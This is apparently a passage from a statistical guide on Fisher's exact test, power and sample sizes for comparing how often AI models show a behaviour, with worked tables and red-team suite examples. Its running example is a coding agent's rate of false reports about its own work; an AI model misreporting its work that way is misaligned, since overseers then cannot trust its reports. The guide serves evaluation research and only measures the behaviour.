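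Dupont (1986), in *Sensitivity of Fisher's exact test to minor perturbations in 2 × 2 contingency tables*, called the two-sided p-value extremely sensitive to small changes of this kind. Choi and colleagues report that his remedy was to double the one-sided value, which Yates (1984) also recommends. Fay and Hunsberger (2019), in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*, also prefer doubling, or a one-sided value, when the direction of the difference matters, as it nearly always does in a comparison of models. But the statistical packages R and SAS use the summing definition by default, and the manual for SciPy, a scientific library for Python, warns that other definitions exist. The choice makes no difference with two full arms of 20, but a team that has excluded a run should state which definition it used.

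### Why the actual false positive rate is far below 5%

A test at the 5% level should find a significant difference in about 5% of comparisons between identical models. Fisher's test finds one much less often when counts are small, because very few p-values are possible.

Yates illustrates the problem with a coin. The probability of 8 or more heads in 10 tosses is 0.055, and the probability of 9 or more is 0.011, so no result has a one-sided p-value between those two. Someone who tests fair coins for an excess of heads at the 5% level therefore needs at least 9 heads to call a coin biased, and will wrongly do so for 1.1% of the coins.

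Fixing the total number of cases makes the steps even coarser. Choi and colleagues count 11 × 11 = 121 possible pairs of counts for two arms of 10, but only 7 when the total is fixed at 6 cases. Two arms of 20 have 441 possible pairs, but only 10 add up to the coding agent's total of 9. *Do Baseline P-Values Follow a Uniform Distribution in Randomised Trials?* simulated 10,000 comparisons of two groups of 10, both with a true rate of 50%, and found only a handful of different p-values.

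The actual false positive rate can be calculated without simulation because there are few enough possible tables to list. For two arms of 100, which have 10,201 possible tables, *On the incorrect use of Carlisle's method for dichotomous variables* (2022) describes computing the p-value of each table and the table's probability under the null hypothesis. The false positive rate is the sum of the probabilities of the tables with p-values at or below 0.05.

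For two arms of 20 with a true rate of 10% in both, the test's actual false positive rate is 1.2%. The first arm has no cases with probability 12.2%, and the second has 5 or more with probability 4.3%, so both happen 0.52% of the time. The first arm has 1 case and the second has 7 or more 0.06% of the time. Pairs with 2 or more cases in the lower arm add about 0.002%. These probabilities add up to 0.59%, and doubling that to include the reversed pairs gives 1.2%.

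The same calculation at other true rates gives:

| True rate in both arms | Actual false positive rate of the two-sided test at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0002% |
| 5% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 2.0% |

The two-sided test's false-positive rate peaks at about 2.5%, half the nominal level. One-sided tests do no better. The statistician Joseph Berkson published their false-positive rates at a nominal 5% in 1978. In the extract that Yates reprints, the rate for arms of 20 is 2.1% when the true rate in both arms is 50%, and 2.3% when it is 20%.

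Sorting the tables by their total shows why the rate nearly vanishes for rare behaviours.

| Total count | Splits with p ≤ 0.05 | False positive rate, given this total | How often this total occurs at a true rate of 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | none | 0% | 95.2% | 62.9% |
| 5 | 0–5 | 4.7% | 3.4% | 16.5% |
| 6 | 0–6 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 10.7% |
| 7 | 0–7 | 0.8% | 0.3% | 5.8% |
| 8 | 0–8, 1–7 | 4.4% | 0.06% | 2.6% |
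| 9 or more | varies | always below 5% | 0.01% | 1.5% |

When the total number of outputs showing the behaviour across both arms is 4 or less, even the most lopsided split has a p-value of at least 0.106, so the difference cannot be significant. If both true rates are 5%, the total is that low in 95% of comparisons. For nearly all of the other 5%, the false positive rate given the total is between 0.8% and 4.8%. The average false positive rate over all comparisons is 0.2%.

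The third column also shows what "exact" means in the test's name. Fay and Hunsberger found at least four meanings of the word in statistics, and use it for tests whose false positive rate never exceeds the stated level. Fisher's test meets that standard for each total separately, so it also meets it at every true rate, because the true rate only changes how often each total occurs. At a stated level of 5%, the test's false positive rate is below 5%, though a reader could easily take the name to mean exactly 5%.

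The test's low false positive rate is useful to a team that wants to avoid reporting a spurious difference. If a laboratory made 100 comparisons between identical models with a true rate of 10%, it should expect about one false positive, compared with five at the nominal 5% level. The drawback is low power. A result of "no significant difference" is especially uninformative when the two arms have four or fewer cases in total, because no split of those cases could have been significant.

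Yates thought the problem was the fixed 5% threshold and advised always reporting the p-value obtained. This takes a team no extra work, though it should also publish the two counts.

### Tea cups and sampled outputs

The best-known example of the test is the tea experiment in Fisher (1956), *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea*, a reprinted chapter from his 1935 book on experimental design. A woman said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. Fisher planned to give her eight cups in random order, four of each kind, and to tell her that there were four of each. She had to sort them into the two groups of four.

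There are C(8,4) = 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so someone with no such ability would get everything right once in 70 attempts, a p-value of 0.014. There are 16 ways to get three of each kind right. Adding the perfect score makes 17 in 70, or 0.243, so a single pair of mistakes would leave her claim without good support. Fisher also noted that three cups of each kind would be too few for an experimenter who ignores results with a probability as high as 1 in 20, because even a perfect score has that probability. A comparison of two models with 4 cases in total has the same problem, since even if all 4 come from one model, the probability is about 1 in 20.

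In this experiment both margins are fixed. Fisher decided that four cups would have the milk first, and the woman, knowing this, would put exactly four cups in that group. Yates calls the design a classic but "somewhat rare" example of fixed margins. A team that samples a model fixes only the number of outputs in each arm. It saw 9 false reports in 40 runs, but if it repeated the study it might see 6 or 13. The p-value of 0.127 is calculated as if every repetition would give a total of 9.

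Fisher considered a version of his experiment without the fixed totals, in which a coin toss would decide how to prepare each cup. The chance of guessing all eight cups correctly would then be 1 in 256, and the chance of guessing at least seven correctly would be 9 in 256, or 3.5%, so the woman could make one mistake and still succeed. He granted that this made the experiment more sensitive without adding cups, but he preferred the fixed design for a tasting, partly because the coin tosses might occasionally make all the cups the same and bewilder her.

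The two designs also differ in their source of randomness. In the tea experiment, the cups are assigned at random, so the 70 selections are equally likely to be correct even if the cups differ in strength or temperature. A team cannot assign a finished run at random to the standard or the retrained version, so its p-value relies on the assumptions of the binomial model instead.

Fisher warned that if every milk-first cup also had sugar in it and the others had none, the woman could separate the two groups by the sugar alone, and would then label every cup correctly half the time by luck. Similarly, if a team runs the standard agent on Monday and the retrained one on Thursday, and a website that both depend on changes in between, any difference the test detects may come from the website rather than the retraining. Running the two versions alternately or in random order, with the same tools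 and the same judge, removes much of that risk.

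## Power at 20 outputs per arm and the sample sizes needed

A direct calculation shows that with 20 outputs per arm, Fisher's test has only 36% power to detect a rise in the coding agent's rate of false reports from 10% to 35%.

First list every pair of counts that Fisher's test calls significant. Then work out how likely each pair is at the assumed true rates, by multiplying one binomial probability for each arm. The power is the sum:

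power = Σ C(20,a) p₁^a (1 − p₁)^(20−a) × C(20,b) p₂^b (1 − p₂)^(20−b), over all significant pairs (a,b)

Grouping the pairs by the count in the standard arm is easiest. If that count is 0, for instance, the retrained arm needs at least 5 cases.

| Count in the standard arm | Probability at 10% | Retrained arm needs at least | Probability of that at 35% | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2% | 5 | 88.2% | 10.7% |
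| 1 | 27.0% | 7 | 58.3% | 15.8% |
| 2 | 28.5% | 9 | 23.8% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 19.0% | 10 | 12.2% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 9.0% | 11 | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| 5 or more | 4.3% | 13 or more | 0.6% or less | 0.02% |

The products add up to a power of 36%. Significant results in the wrong direction, such as 5 v 0, add about a thousandth of a percentage point. The most likely outcome at these true rates is 2 and 7, which is not significant, so a power below one half makes sense.

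The same calculation for other true rates, with 20 outputs per arm:

| Lower true rate | Higher: 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 37% | 88% | 99% |
| 5% | 2% | 17% | 59% | 89% |
| 10% | | 7% | 36% | 74% |
| 20% | | | 11% | 41% |

Researchers usually aim for 80% power. With 20 outputs per arm, they reach it only if the rate of the behaviour rises from 0% to about 31%, from 5% to about 44%, or from 10% to about 53%. If the rate doubled from 5% to 10%, the test would miss the change 98 times in 100, even though a change of that size would matter to anyone deploying the model.

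Some AI studies report the smallest gap they could have detected. *Capable but Careless* (2026), which measures how often computer-using agents disclose information they shouldn't, gives 11.7 percentage points for 117 runs and 17.2 points for 50, both at 80% power. These figures look too small for a comparison of two arms. The standardised difference for 117 runs, 0.259, equals 2.80/√117, which is the formula for comparing one arm with a rate known in advance. The difference between two arms of 117 has a standard error √2 times as large, so the detectable gap would be nearer 17 points. The study's main differences are much larger than that, so the error probably doesn't affect them.

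*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a paper on the brands that language models recommend, re-examined three studies that had run each query five times. Their power to detect even a large effect in a single comparison was between 0.15 and 0.23. Those studies counted brands and used other tests, but five runs were too few for them as well.

### Why significant differences are exaggerated

Low power also makes significant results likely to overstate the true gap. Suppose the true rates are 5% and 20%, a gap of 15 points. With 20 outputs per arm, the smallest gap that can be significant under Fisher's test is 25 points, from counts of 0 and 5. Every significant result in the right direction therefore overstates the true gap by at least two thirds.

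Most significant results overstate the true gap by more than that. Their average gap, weighting each pair of counts by its probability, is 30 points, twice the true gap. The table repeats this calculation for other rates.

| True rates | True gap | Power | Average gap when significant | Exaggeration | Significant results in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% v 10% | 5 points | 2% | 27 points | 5.4 times | 2% |
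| 10% v 20% | 10 points | 7% | 31 points | 3.1 times | 0.9% |
| 5% v 20% | 15 points | 17% | 30 points | 2.0 times | 0.02% |
| 10% v 35% | 25 points | 36% | 38 points | 1.5 times | 0.004% |
| 5% v 35% | 30 points | 59% | 37 points | 1.2 times | below 0.001% |
| 0% v 35% | 35 points | 88% | 37 points | 1.1 times | none |

Among statistically significant results, the average observed gap is almost the same whether the true gap is 5 points or 15. So a reader who sees "a 30-point increase, p < 0.05" from 20 outputs per arm learns something about the direction of the change but very little about its size.

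Gelman and Tuerlinckx named these two problems in 2000, and Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, showed how to calculate them for a particular study. A Type M error is one of magnitude, and the exaggeration ratio measures it: the average size of a significant estimate divided by the true effect. A Type S error is a significant estimate with the wrong sign. If estimates follow a bell curve with standard error s around a true effect D, then

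power = 1 − Φ(1.96 − D/s) + Φ(−1.96 − D/s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The last term is the chance of a significant result in the wrong direction, and dividing it by the power gives the Type S error rate. At 80% power, significant estimates are only 1.12 times too large on average. Gelman and Carlin put the start of trouble with magnitude at a power below 50%, and with sign at a power below 10%. The exact figures for 20 outputs per arm fit that description well.

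One of Gelman and Carlin's examples is a psychology paper that found a 17-point difference in voting preferences between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of 8.1 points and a p-value of 0.035. Polls show that few voters change their minds during a campaign, so Gelman and Carlin took 2 points to be near the top of the plausible range. If the true difference was 2 points, the study had 6% power, and a significant estimate had a 24% chance of being in the wrong direction and would be 9.7 times too large on average.

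Gelman and Carlin insist that the assumed effect size come from outside the study, as the 2 points did. Putting a study's own estimate into the power formula is circular, because an estimate that is large by chance makes the study look well powered. The 36% power for the coding agent has this weakness, since it was calculated from the shares the team observed, 10% and 35%. If earlier retraining runs had typically moved the rate by 10 points, the relevant row would be 10% v 20%, where the power is 7%.

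*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these quantities help with neither designing a study nor interpreting one. One objection is that a sceptic can always make a significant result look unreliable by assuming a tiny true effect. The paper recommends testing against the smallest difference that would matter, and reporting the critical effect size, the smallest observed effect that could have been significant. When one arm of 20 has zero cases, this is 25 percentage points, and a team can report it without guessing the true rates. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, says he would not usually use these tools either, because he doesn't want to summarise data by statistical significance at all.

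The dispute is mainly about what to calculate after a study. Nobody in it denies that selecting significant results inflates the estimated effects. A team that finds 0 v 6 and wants to know how large the effect is can draw a fresh sample from both versions and report the new gap, whatever its size. The new estimate isn't inflated, because it doesn't have to be significant to be reported.

### How many outputs to draw

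The usual sample-size formula comes from the bell curve. With n outputs per arm and an average rate p̄ = (p₁ + p₂)/2, chance differences between two identical arms have a standard deviation of √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level declares a difference when the observed gap is more than 1.96 times that. For 80% power, the true gap has to be above this threshold by another 0.84 standard deviations, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. This second standard deviation is calculated from the two separate rates. So

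|p₁ − p₂| = 1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n) + 0.84 √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n)

Solving for n gives the formula in *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample sizes for medical researchers:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 5% and 20%, the average rate is 12.5%. The first term in the bracket is 1.96 × √0.21875 = 0.917 and the second is 0.84 × √0.2075 = 0.383. The square of their sum is 1.69, and dividing this by 0.15² gives about 75 outputs per arm.

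That is too few for Fisher's test. Counts move in whole steps and the bell curve doesn't, so the formula overstates the power. The continuity correction allows for this by subtracting 1/n from the observed gap before testing it. The corrected sample size is

n′ = (n/4) [1 + √(1 + 4/(n |p₁ − p₂|))]²

For n = 75 and a gap of 0.15, the corrected sample size is 88 per arm. With 20 outputs per arm and true rates of 5% and 20%, the correction lowers the power calculated by the bell-curve method from 29% to 15%. The exact power of Fisher's test is 17%.

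| True rates | Outputs per arm for 80% power | With the continuity correction |
|---|---|---|
| 5% v 35% | 27 | 33 |
| 10% v 35% | 43 | 50 |
| 5% v 20% | 75 | 88 |
| 10% v 20% | 199 | 219 |
| 5% v 10% | 434 | 474 |
| 1% v 10% | 100 | 121 |
| 1% v 5% | 284 | 332 |
| 1% v 2% | 2,318 | 2,514 |
| 0.5% v 1% | 4,673 | 5,065 |

At the $20 per agent run assumed earlier, detecting a difference between 5% and 20% would cost about $3,500, and detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% would cost about $200,000. All of these figures are for independent outputs, and they can be higher when several outputs share a prompt.

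For rare behaviours, the number of cases matters more than the number of outputs. To detect a halving of a small rate p, the formula requires about 47/p outputs per arm. The arm with the higher rate would have about 47 cases and the other about 24, whether p is 5% or 0.01%. A team can use this to quickly check any claim that something halved a rare behaviour. If the two arms had only a handful of cases between them, the study had little chance of detecting a halving.

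The correction is approximate, and it overestimates the sample size needed when one rate is zero. For 0% v 35%, it gives 23 outputs per arm, but 18 are enough by exact calculation. *power twoproportions*, a manual entry for the statistical package Stata, explains that the software computes the exact power of Fisher's test but users have to search for a sample size themselves. SAS's *The POWER Procedure* instead approximates this power with that of another continuity-adjusted test, which is similar.

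Finding the sample size needed is awkward because adding outputs can reduce power. With 24 outputs per arm, counts of 0 and 5 have a p-value of 0.0496. With 25, the p-value is 0.0502, so the second arm needs 6 cases for significance at the 5% level. If the true rates are 0% and 20%, the extra output per arm cuts the power from 54% to 38%. Stata gives a milder example and repeats Chernick and Liu's recommendation to choose the smallest sample size beyond which the power never drops below the target.

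*Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* describes assuming too large an effect as the most common error in planning a comparison of two groups. A pilot study with 20 outputs per arm makes this error more likely. If the pilot finds the behaviour in 0 outputs in one arm and 6 in the other, and the team then plans for rates of 0% and 30%, they will draw about as many outputs as before and will probably fail to repeat the result.

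### Equal and unequal arms

A team sometimes has more outputs from one model than from the other, perhaps because one is cheaper to run. For a given total number of outputs, an equal split between the models is usually close to the best choice. The figures below are for comparing rates of 5% and 20% at 80% power, without the continuity correction.

| Allocation | Outputs in the 5% arm | Outputs in the 20% arm | Total |
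|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| Twice as many in the 5% arm | 104 | 52 | 156 |
| Twice as many in the 20% arm | 60 | 119 | 179 |

If the arms must be unequal, extra outputs add more power in the arm with the lower rate, because they lower the overall share of cases, and the threshold for significance depends on that share. At very low rates, unequal arms can even need a smaller total sample than equal ones. Stata's example compares death rates of 1.5% without aspirin and 0.1% with it. Equal groups need 1,270 people in total, while 412 without aspirin and 824 with it make 1,236. The saving is under 3%, and the same formula gives a total of about 1,570 if the group without aspirin is twice as large instead. A team that doesn't know which model will have the lower rate should keep the arms equal.

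Existing data can reduce the number of new runs needed. Suppose a company has logged enough runs of its current agent to know that its rate of false reports is 5%. To detect a rise to 20%, it then needs only about 32 runs of the new version, compared with 88 runs of each version if it has no existing data. This only works if the old runs came from the same procedure as the new ones.

### Comparing two models and bounding one

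Developers often test safety with a fixed set of adversarial prompts, which are meant to elicit harmful responses, and report how many succeed. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts per arm for a one-sided test or 4,670 for a two-sided one. The two-sided figure differs slightly from the 4,673 in the table above because it matches a simpler formula that uses the two separate rates throughout. The correction for Fisher's test would raise the two-sided figure to about 5,065.

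None of the eight test suites that Kaur examined comes close.

| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect 1% v 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% |

The other four suites fall within this range. At a harm rate of 8%, half of the eight suites have enough power to detect a halving of that rate. Kaur assumed these harm rates because published estimates are sparse. The suites also measure different things. The 250 XSTest prompts are harmless and test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The percentages therefore describe the suites' sample sizes, not their quality.

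These percentages are low, and they would be lower still under Fisher's test. They come from simulations and match a one-sided z-test, which uses a normal approximation to compare two proportions. With 250 outputs per arm, 0 v 3 is significant under the z-test, and its power, calculated exactly, is 14.8%. Fisher's one-sided test requires 0 v 5, and its power is 3.6%.

Kaur separates this task from showing that a single model's harm rate is below some limit, which needs far fewer prompts. If 299 outputs are all clean, the 95% upper bound is below 1%, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many prompts. A clean run on AdvBench's 520 prompts gives a bound of 0.57%. A suite can therefore be much too small to show that a new model is safer than the old one, yet large enough to show that the new model's harm rate on such prompts is below 1%.

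This argument assumes a clean run, which even a model that meets the 1% limit may not produce. A model with a true rate of 0.5% is well under the limit but has only a 7% chance of getting through 520 prompts without a harmful response, so a developer who requires a clean run will fail most such models.

To measure how much a clean run shows, Kaur uses a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the result if the model has the higher, unacceptable rate p_u, divided by its probability if the model has the lower, acceptable rate p_s. For no cases in n independent outputs,

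Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n

Multiplying the prior odds that the rate is the higher one by Λ₀ gives the odds after a clean run, so a Λ₀ near 1 means the run barely changed the odds. For 520 prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, Λ₀ is 0.07, so a clean run cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of nearly 14. For the same number of prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ₀ is 0.77.

If none of the 20 outputs shows the behaviour, the likelihood ratio for a 10% rate against a 5% rate is 0.9²⁰/0.95²⁰, or 0.34. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely would now give the 10% rate a probability of about 25%. For 1% against 0.5%, the ratio is 0.90, and the probability of the higher rate would fall only from 50% to 47%.

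Turned round, the formula gives the number of clean outputs needed for a chosen strength of evidence. Kaur's figures are for telling a rate from half that rate:

| Clean run cuts the odds by a factor of | Higher rate 1% | Higher rate 0.1% | Higher rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The factor should depend on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two rates seem equally likely beforehand, the odds that the model is unsafe have to fall by a factor of 100 before release is the better choice.

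A single harmful response doesn't always count against the model. One case in 20 outputs has a probability of 27% if the true rate is 10% and 38% if it is 5%, so it slightly favours the lower rate. When the candidate rates are 1% and 0.5%, one case favours the higher rate by a factor of 1.8 and is much stronger evidence than a clean sample. For 520 prompts, comparing a rate with half that rate, Kaur finds that one case and a clean run are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 0.13%. Above that, a clean run is stronger evidence.

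A better test procedure can make a result more informative without drawing more outputs. The formula works for any procedure if p_u and p_s are the rates at which it brings out harm in an unsafe model and in an acceptable one. Kaur gives the invented example of an expert attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed attack cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 9. The same reduction would take about 4,400 clean prompts at rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. An attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones is much less informative, so a high success rate alone isn't enough. Measuring p_u requires a model already known to be unsafe, and Kaur notes that developers almost never report this rate. The whole attack counts as one trial, however many prompts the expert sends, because each prompt depends on the replies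 to earlier ones.

Comparisons of two models benefit in the same way. Telling a rate of 10% from 20% takes 219 outputs per arm, while telling 1% from 2% takes 2,514, although the rate doubles in both cases. A team that can find prompts on which the behaviour is ten times as common therefore needs less than a tenth of the outputs, provided it reports the result as a comparison on those prompts. Without such prompts, simple sampling becomes impractical as the behaviour gets rarer. Kaur calculates that, with a limit of 100,000 prompts, a clean run cannot even halve the odds for behaviours rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, so researchers need other methods for those.

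## Simulation studies of Fisher's test and its alternatives

With 20 outputs per arm, Fisher's test at the 5% level gives a false positive in at most about 2.5% of comparisons. A test with a false positive rate closer to 5% would detect more real differences from the same 40 outputs. Statisticians have had such tests since the 1940s and still disagree about whether to use them.

### Should the total count be fixed?

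Statisticians call Fisher's test conditional because it fixes the total count. An unconditional test also includes the other totals the study could have produced. The British statistician George Barnard proposed the first unconditional test.

The argument for Barnard's approach is that the team fixed only the size of each arm, so the total number of outputs showing the behaviour would vary across repeated studies. Over all those totals, Fisher's test gives false positives far less often than the 5% it is allowed. *Conditional and Unconditional Tests (and Sample Size) Based on Multiple Comparisons* cites a figure of up to 26% for the information lost by conditioning on the total. Some unconditional tests declare a difference whenever Fisher's test does, and sometimes when it doesn't, while keeping the false positive rate at or below 5%. Anyone who cares about long-run error rates seems to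 have little reason to prefer Fisher's test to these.

Fisher's defenders reply that a team should care about the error rate among comparisons like its own. Suppose a test calls a 0–4 split significant. When two identical models produce 4 cases in total, all 4 come from one model 10.6% of the time, so the test wrongly declares a difference in 10.6% of those comparisons. Its overall error rate stays below 5% partly because it never declares a difference when the total is 3 or less. On this view, the low overall rate should not reassure a team that has already counted 4 cases.

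Yates's objection to a fixed 5% threshold also counts against unconditional tests, because their extra power matters mainly to people who use such a threshold. According to Fay and Hunsberger, most of the statisticians who discussed his 1984 defence of conditioning agreed with him, including Barnard himself. They also cite Chernoff's calculation that the total carries little information about the difference unless the true rates are very far apart. The 26% is therefore presumably a worst case.

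In theory, a conditional test can have a false-positive rate of exactly 5% if borderline results are settled at random. Nobody does this, because two researchers with identical data could reach opposite conclusions. In Fay and Hunsberger's example, which compares 1 in 6 with 7 in 9, the randomised version of Fisher's test gives a significant result 70.3% of the time, so two researchers would disagree 41.7% of the time.

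Both sides' mathematics is correct. A laboratory that screens hundreds of model versions and wants few false alarms overall has good reason to use an unconditional test, but the argument for a conditional test is stronger for someone interpreting a single table.

### Four other tests applied to 0–4 and 1–6

Fisher's test gives p-values of 0.106 for a 0–4 split and 0.091 for 1–6. Both are close enough to 0.05 for the choice of test to matter.

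The uncorrected chi-squared test is the simplest alternative. It divides the observed gap by its standard error, using the pooled rate of both arms, and compares the result with a bell curve. For two arms of 20 with a difference d between the counts and a total of t, the squared ratio is

χ² = 40 d² / [t(40 − t)]

For 1–6, this is 40 × 25/(7 × 33) = 4.33, which gives a p-value of 0.037. For 0–4, it is 4.44, and the p-value is 0.035. The test is approximate, so its false positive rate may exceed 5%. The continuity correction raises the p-value for 1–6 to 0.096, close to Fisher's.

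The mid-p correction keeps Fisher's calculation but counts only half the probability of the observed split, because ordinary p-values from small counts are too large on average. If two models are identical, mid-p values average exactly one half, as p-values from continuous data do. Suppose the observed split is 1–6. The probability of that split is 4.16% and that of the more extreme 0–7 is 0.42%, so Fisher's one-sided p-value is their sum, 4.57%. The one-sided mid-p value is 0.42% + 2.08%, or 2.49%, and doubling it before rounding gives a two-sided value of 0.0499. For 0–4, no split in the same direction is more extreme, so the two-sided mid-p value is half of Fisher's, or 0.053.

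Boschloo's test uses Fisher's p-value only to rank the possible results. For 1–6, the steps are:

1. Compute Fisher's p-value for all 441 possible pairs of counts.
2. List the pairs with a p-value no larger than that of 1–6. There are 234.
3. Assume that both arms have the same true rate, and add up the probabilities of the listed pairs.
4. Repeat this for every true rate from 0 to 100%, and report the largest sum.

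The largest sum for 1–6 is 0.046, at a true rate of about 25%. For 0–4 it is 0.061, at about 36%.

Barnard's test works the same way but ranks the pairs differently. His original version starts from the most extreme pair, 0 and 20, and repeatedly adds whichever neighbouring pair keeps the p-value lowest. This is slow to compute. A common substitute, called the Barnard-type test below, ranks the pairs by the chi-squared statistic and then follows steps 2 to 4. Its p-values are 0.039 for 0–4 and 0.049 for 1–6.

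| Test | 0–4 | 1–6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 0.106 | 0.091 |
| Mid-p | 0.053 | 0.0499 |
| Boschloo | 0.061 | 0.046 |
| Barnard-type | 0.039 | 0.049 |
| Chi-squared, uncorrected | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Boschloo's test and the Barnard-type test disagree about 0–4 because they rank results differently. Boschloo's test ranks them by Fisher's p-value, which makes a 5–11 split (0.105) slightly more extreme than 0–4. The probabilities it sums for 0–4 therefore include those of 5–11, as well as 4–10. Both splits are fairly common when both true rates are around 36%, so they increase the sum. The Barnard-type test leaves them out because the chi-squared statistic ranks both as less extreme than 0–4.

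The Barnard-type p-value for 0–4 is the sum at a true rate of 50%, where it is largest, although 4 cases in 40 outputs practically rule that rate out. Berger and Boos proposed searching only the true rates inside a very wide confidence interval and adding a small penalty for the chance that the interval misses the true rate. With a 99.9% interval and a penalty of 0.001, the p-value falls only from 0.039 to 0.038.

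### False positives and power with 20 outputs per arm

In practice, a team needs to know which counts each test calls significant at the 5% level.

| Lower count | Higher count needed: Fisher | Mid-p or Boschloo | Barnard-type | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 10 |

The coding agent's result, 2–7, remains non-significant under all of the alternatives. The mid-p and Boschloo tests share a column because, with two arms of 20, the same pairs are significant under both.

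Summing the probabilities of the significant pairs gives each test's false positive rate, as it did for Fisher's test.

| True rate in both arms | Fisher | Mid-p or Boschloo | Barnard-type | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0002% | 0.0002% | 0.007% | 0.007% |
| 5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 20% | 2.3% | 4.4% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 2.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 5.3% |
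| 50% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 4.3% |

The chi-squared test's false-positive rate peaks at about 5.3%, slightly above the 5% limit. The mid-p test isn't guaranteed to stay within the limit either, but with two arms of 20 its false-positive rate never exceeds 4.6%. When the true rate of the behaviour is 1%, every test's false-positive rate is far below 5%.

Power, calculated in the same way, rises with the false positive rate:

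| True rates | Fisher | Mid-p or Boschloo | Barnard-type | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% v 20% | 37% | 37% | 59% | 59% |
| 5% v 10% | 2% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| 5% v 20% | 17% | 21% | 29% | 29% |
| 10% v 20% | 7% | 11% | 14% | 14% |
| 10% v 35% | 36% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| 5% v 35% | 59% | 69% | 72% | 72% |

The gain is largest when one arm is likely to have no cases, because a 0–4 split counts as significant. The conditional objection also applies most directly here, because the additional detections come from totals of 4. At that total, the test wrongly finds a difference 10.6% of the time if the models are identical.

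Each of these four sets of significant pairs contains the one before it. A team that ran all of the tests and reported the smallest p-value would therefore have a false positive rate of at most 5.3% at the 5% threshold. This practice is much less harmful than choosing a direction or dropping a run after seeing the counts, but it would still mislead readers about borderline results, so the team should name its test in advance.

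### What wider comparisons found

Fay and Hunsberger give an example with 20 outputs per arm and true rates of 40% and 80%. Three unconditional tests of the difference each have 73% power, while the same calculation for Fisher's test gives 65%. An unconditional test can have far less power if it ranks the possible pairs of counts poorly. Power was close to zero when they ranked the pairs by the estimated ratio of the two rates, and about 1% when they used the estimated odds ratio.

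For teams that want more power, Fay and Hunsberger recommend an unconditional test that ranks pairs of counts by the one-sided mid-p value. With two arms of 20, this test has the same thresholds as the Barnard-type test and gives 0–4 a p-value of 0.0498. If a guaranteed limit on false positives isn't essential, they consider the plain mid-p test a good approximation. In a study they cite by Hirji, Tan and Elashoff, the mid-p test's false positive rate typically stayed at or below 5% in 90% to 95% of 3,125 combinations of sample size and true rate. Lydersen, Fagerland and Laake reached a similar view in 2009. Fay and Hunsberger report that the three recommended Boschloo's test or an unconditional version of the chi-squared test, and found that mid-p approximates Boschloo's test well.

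Unconditional tests can also behave strangely. In another of Fay and Hunsberger's examples, counts of 5 in 9 and 7 in 7 have a p-value of 0.0496. One more case in the second arm makes it 8 in 8, which looks like stronger evidence of a difference, but the p-value rises to 0.051.

*An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests* (Baas, Racah and colleagues, 2025) gives the most systematic recent comparison. It treats the choice of significant pairs as a packing problem. Each pair adds some power and some risk of a false positive, and a computer searches for the set with the most power, averaged over all true rates, that stays within the permitted risk at every rate. The paper reports exact power for this optimised test and its alternatives at a one-sided level of 2.5%, which corresponds to a two-sided test at 5%. Both unconditional alternatives below use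 the Berger and Boos adjustment.

| Outputs per arm | True rates | Fisher | Mid-p ranking | Barnard-type | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1% v 27% | 66% | 77% | 84% | 80% |
| 25 | 20% v 58% | 74% | 80% | 80% | 81% |
| 50 | 1% v 15% | 64% | 76% | 81% | 81% |
| 150 | 1% v 7% | 70% | 79% | 80% | 80% |

Averaged over all true rates, the optimised test's advantage over Fisher's is 9.8 percentage points with 10 outputs per arm, 4.7 with 25, 3.1 with 50 and 1.1 with 150. Near a rate of 1%, however, the advantage is still 10 points with 150 per arm. The average understates the gain for rare behaviours because it gives true rates of 60% and 2% equal weight. In the first row, the Barnard-type test has more power than the optimised one, which has less power at low rates in exchange for more elsewhere.

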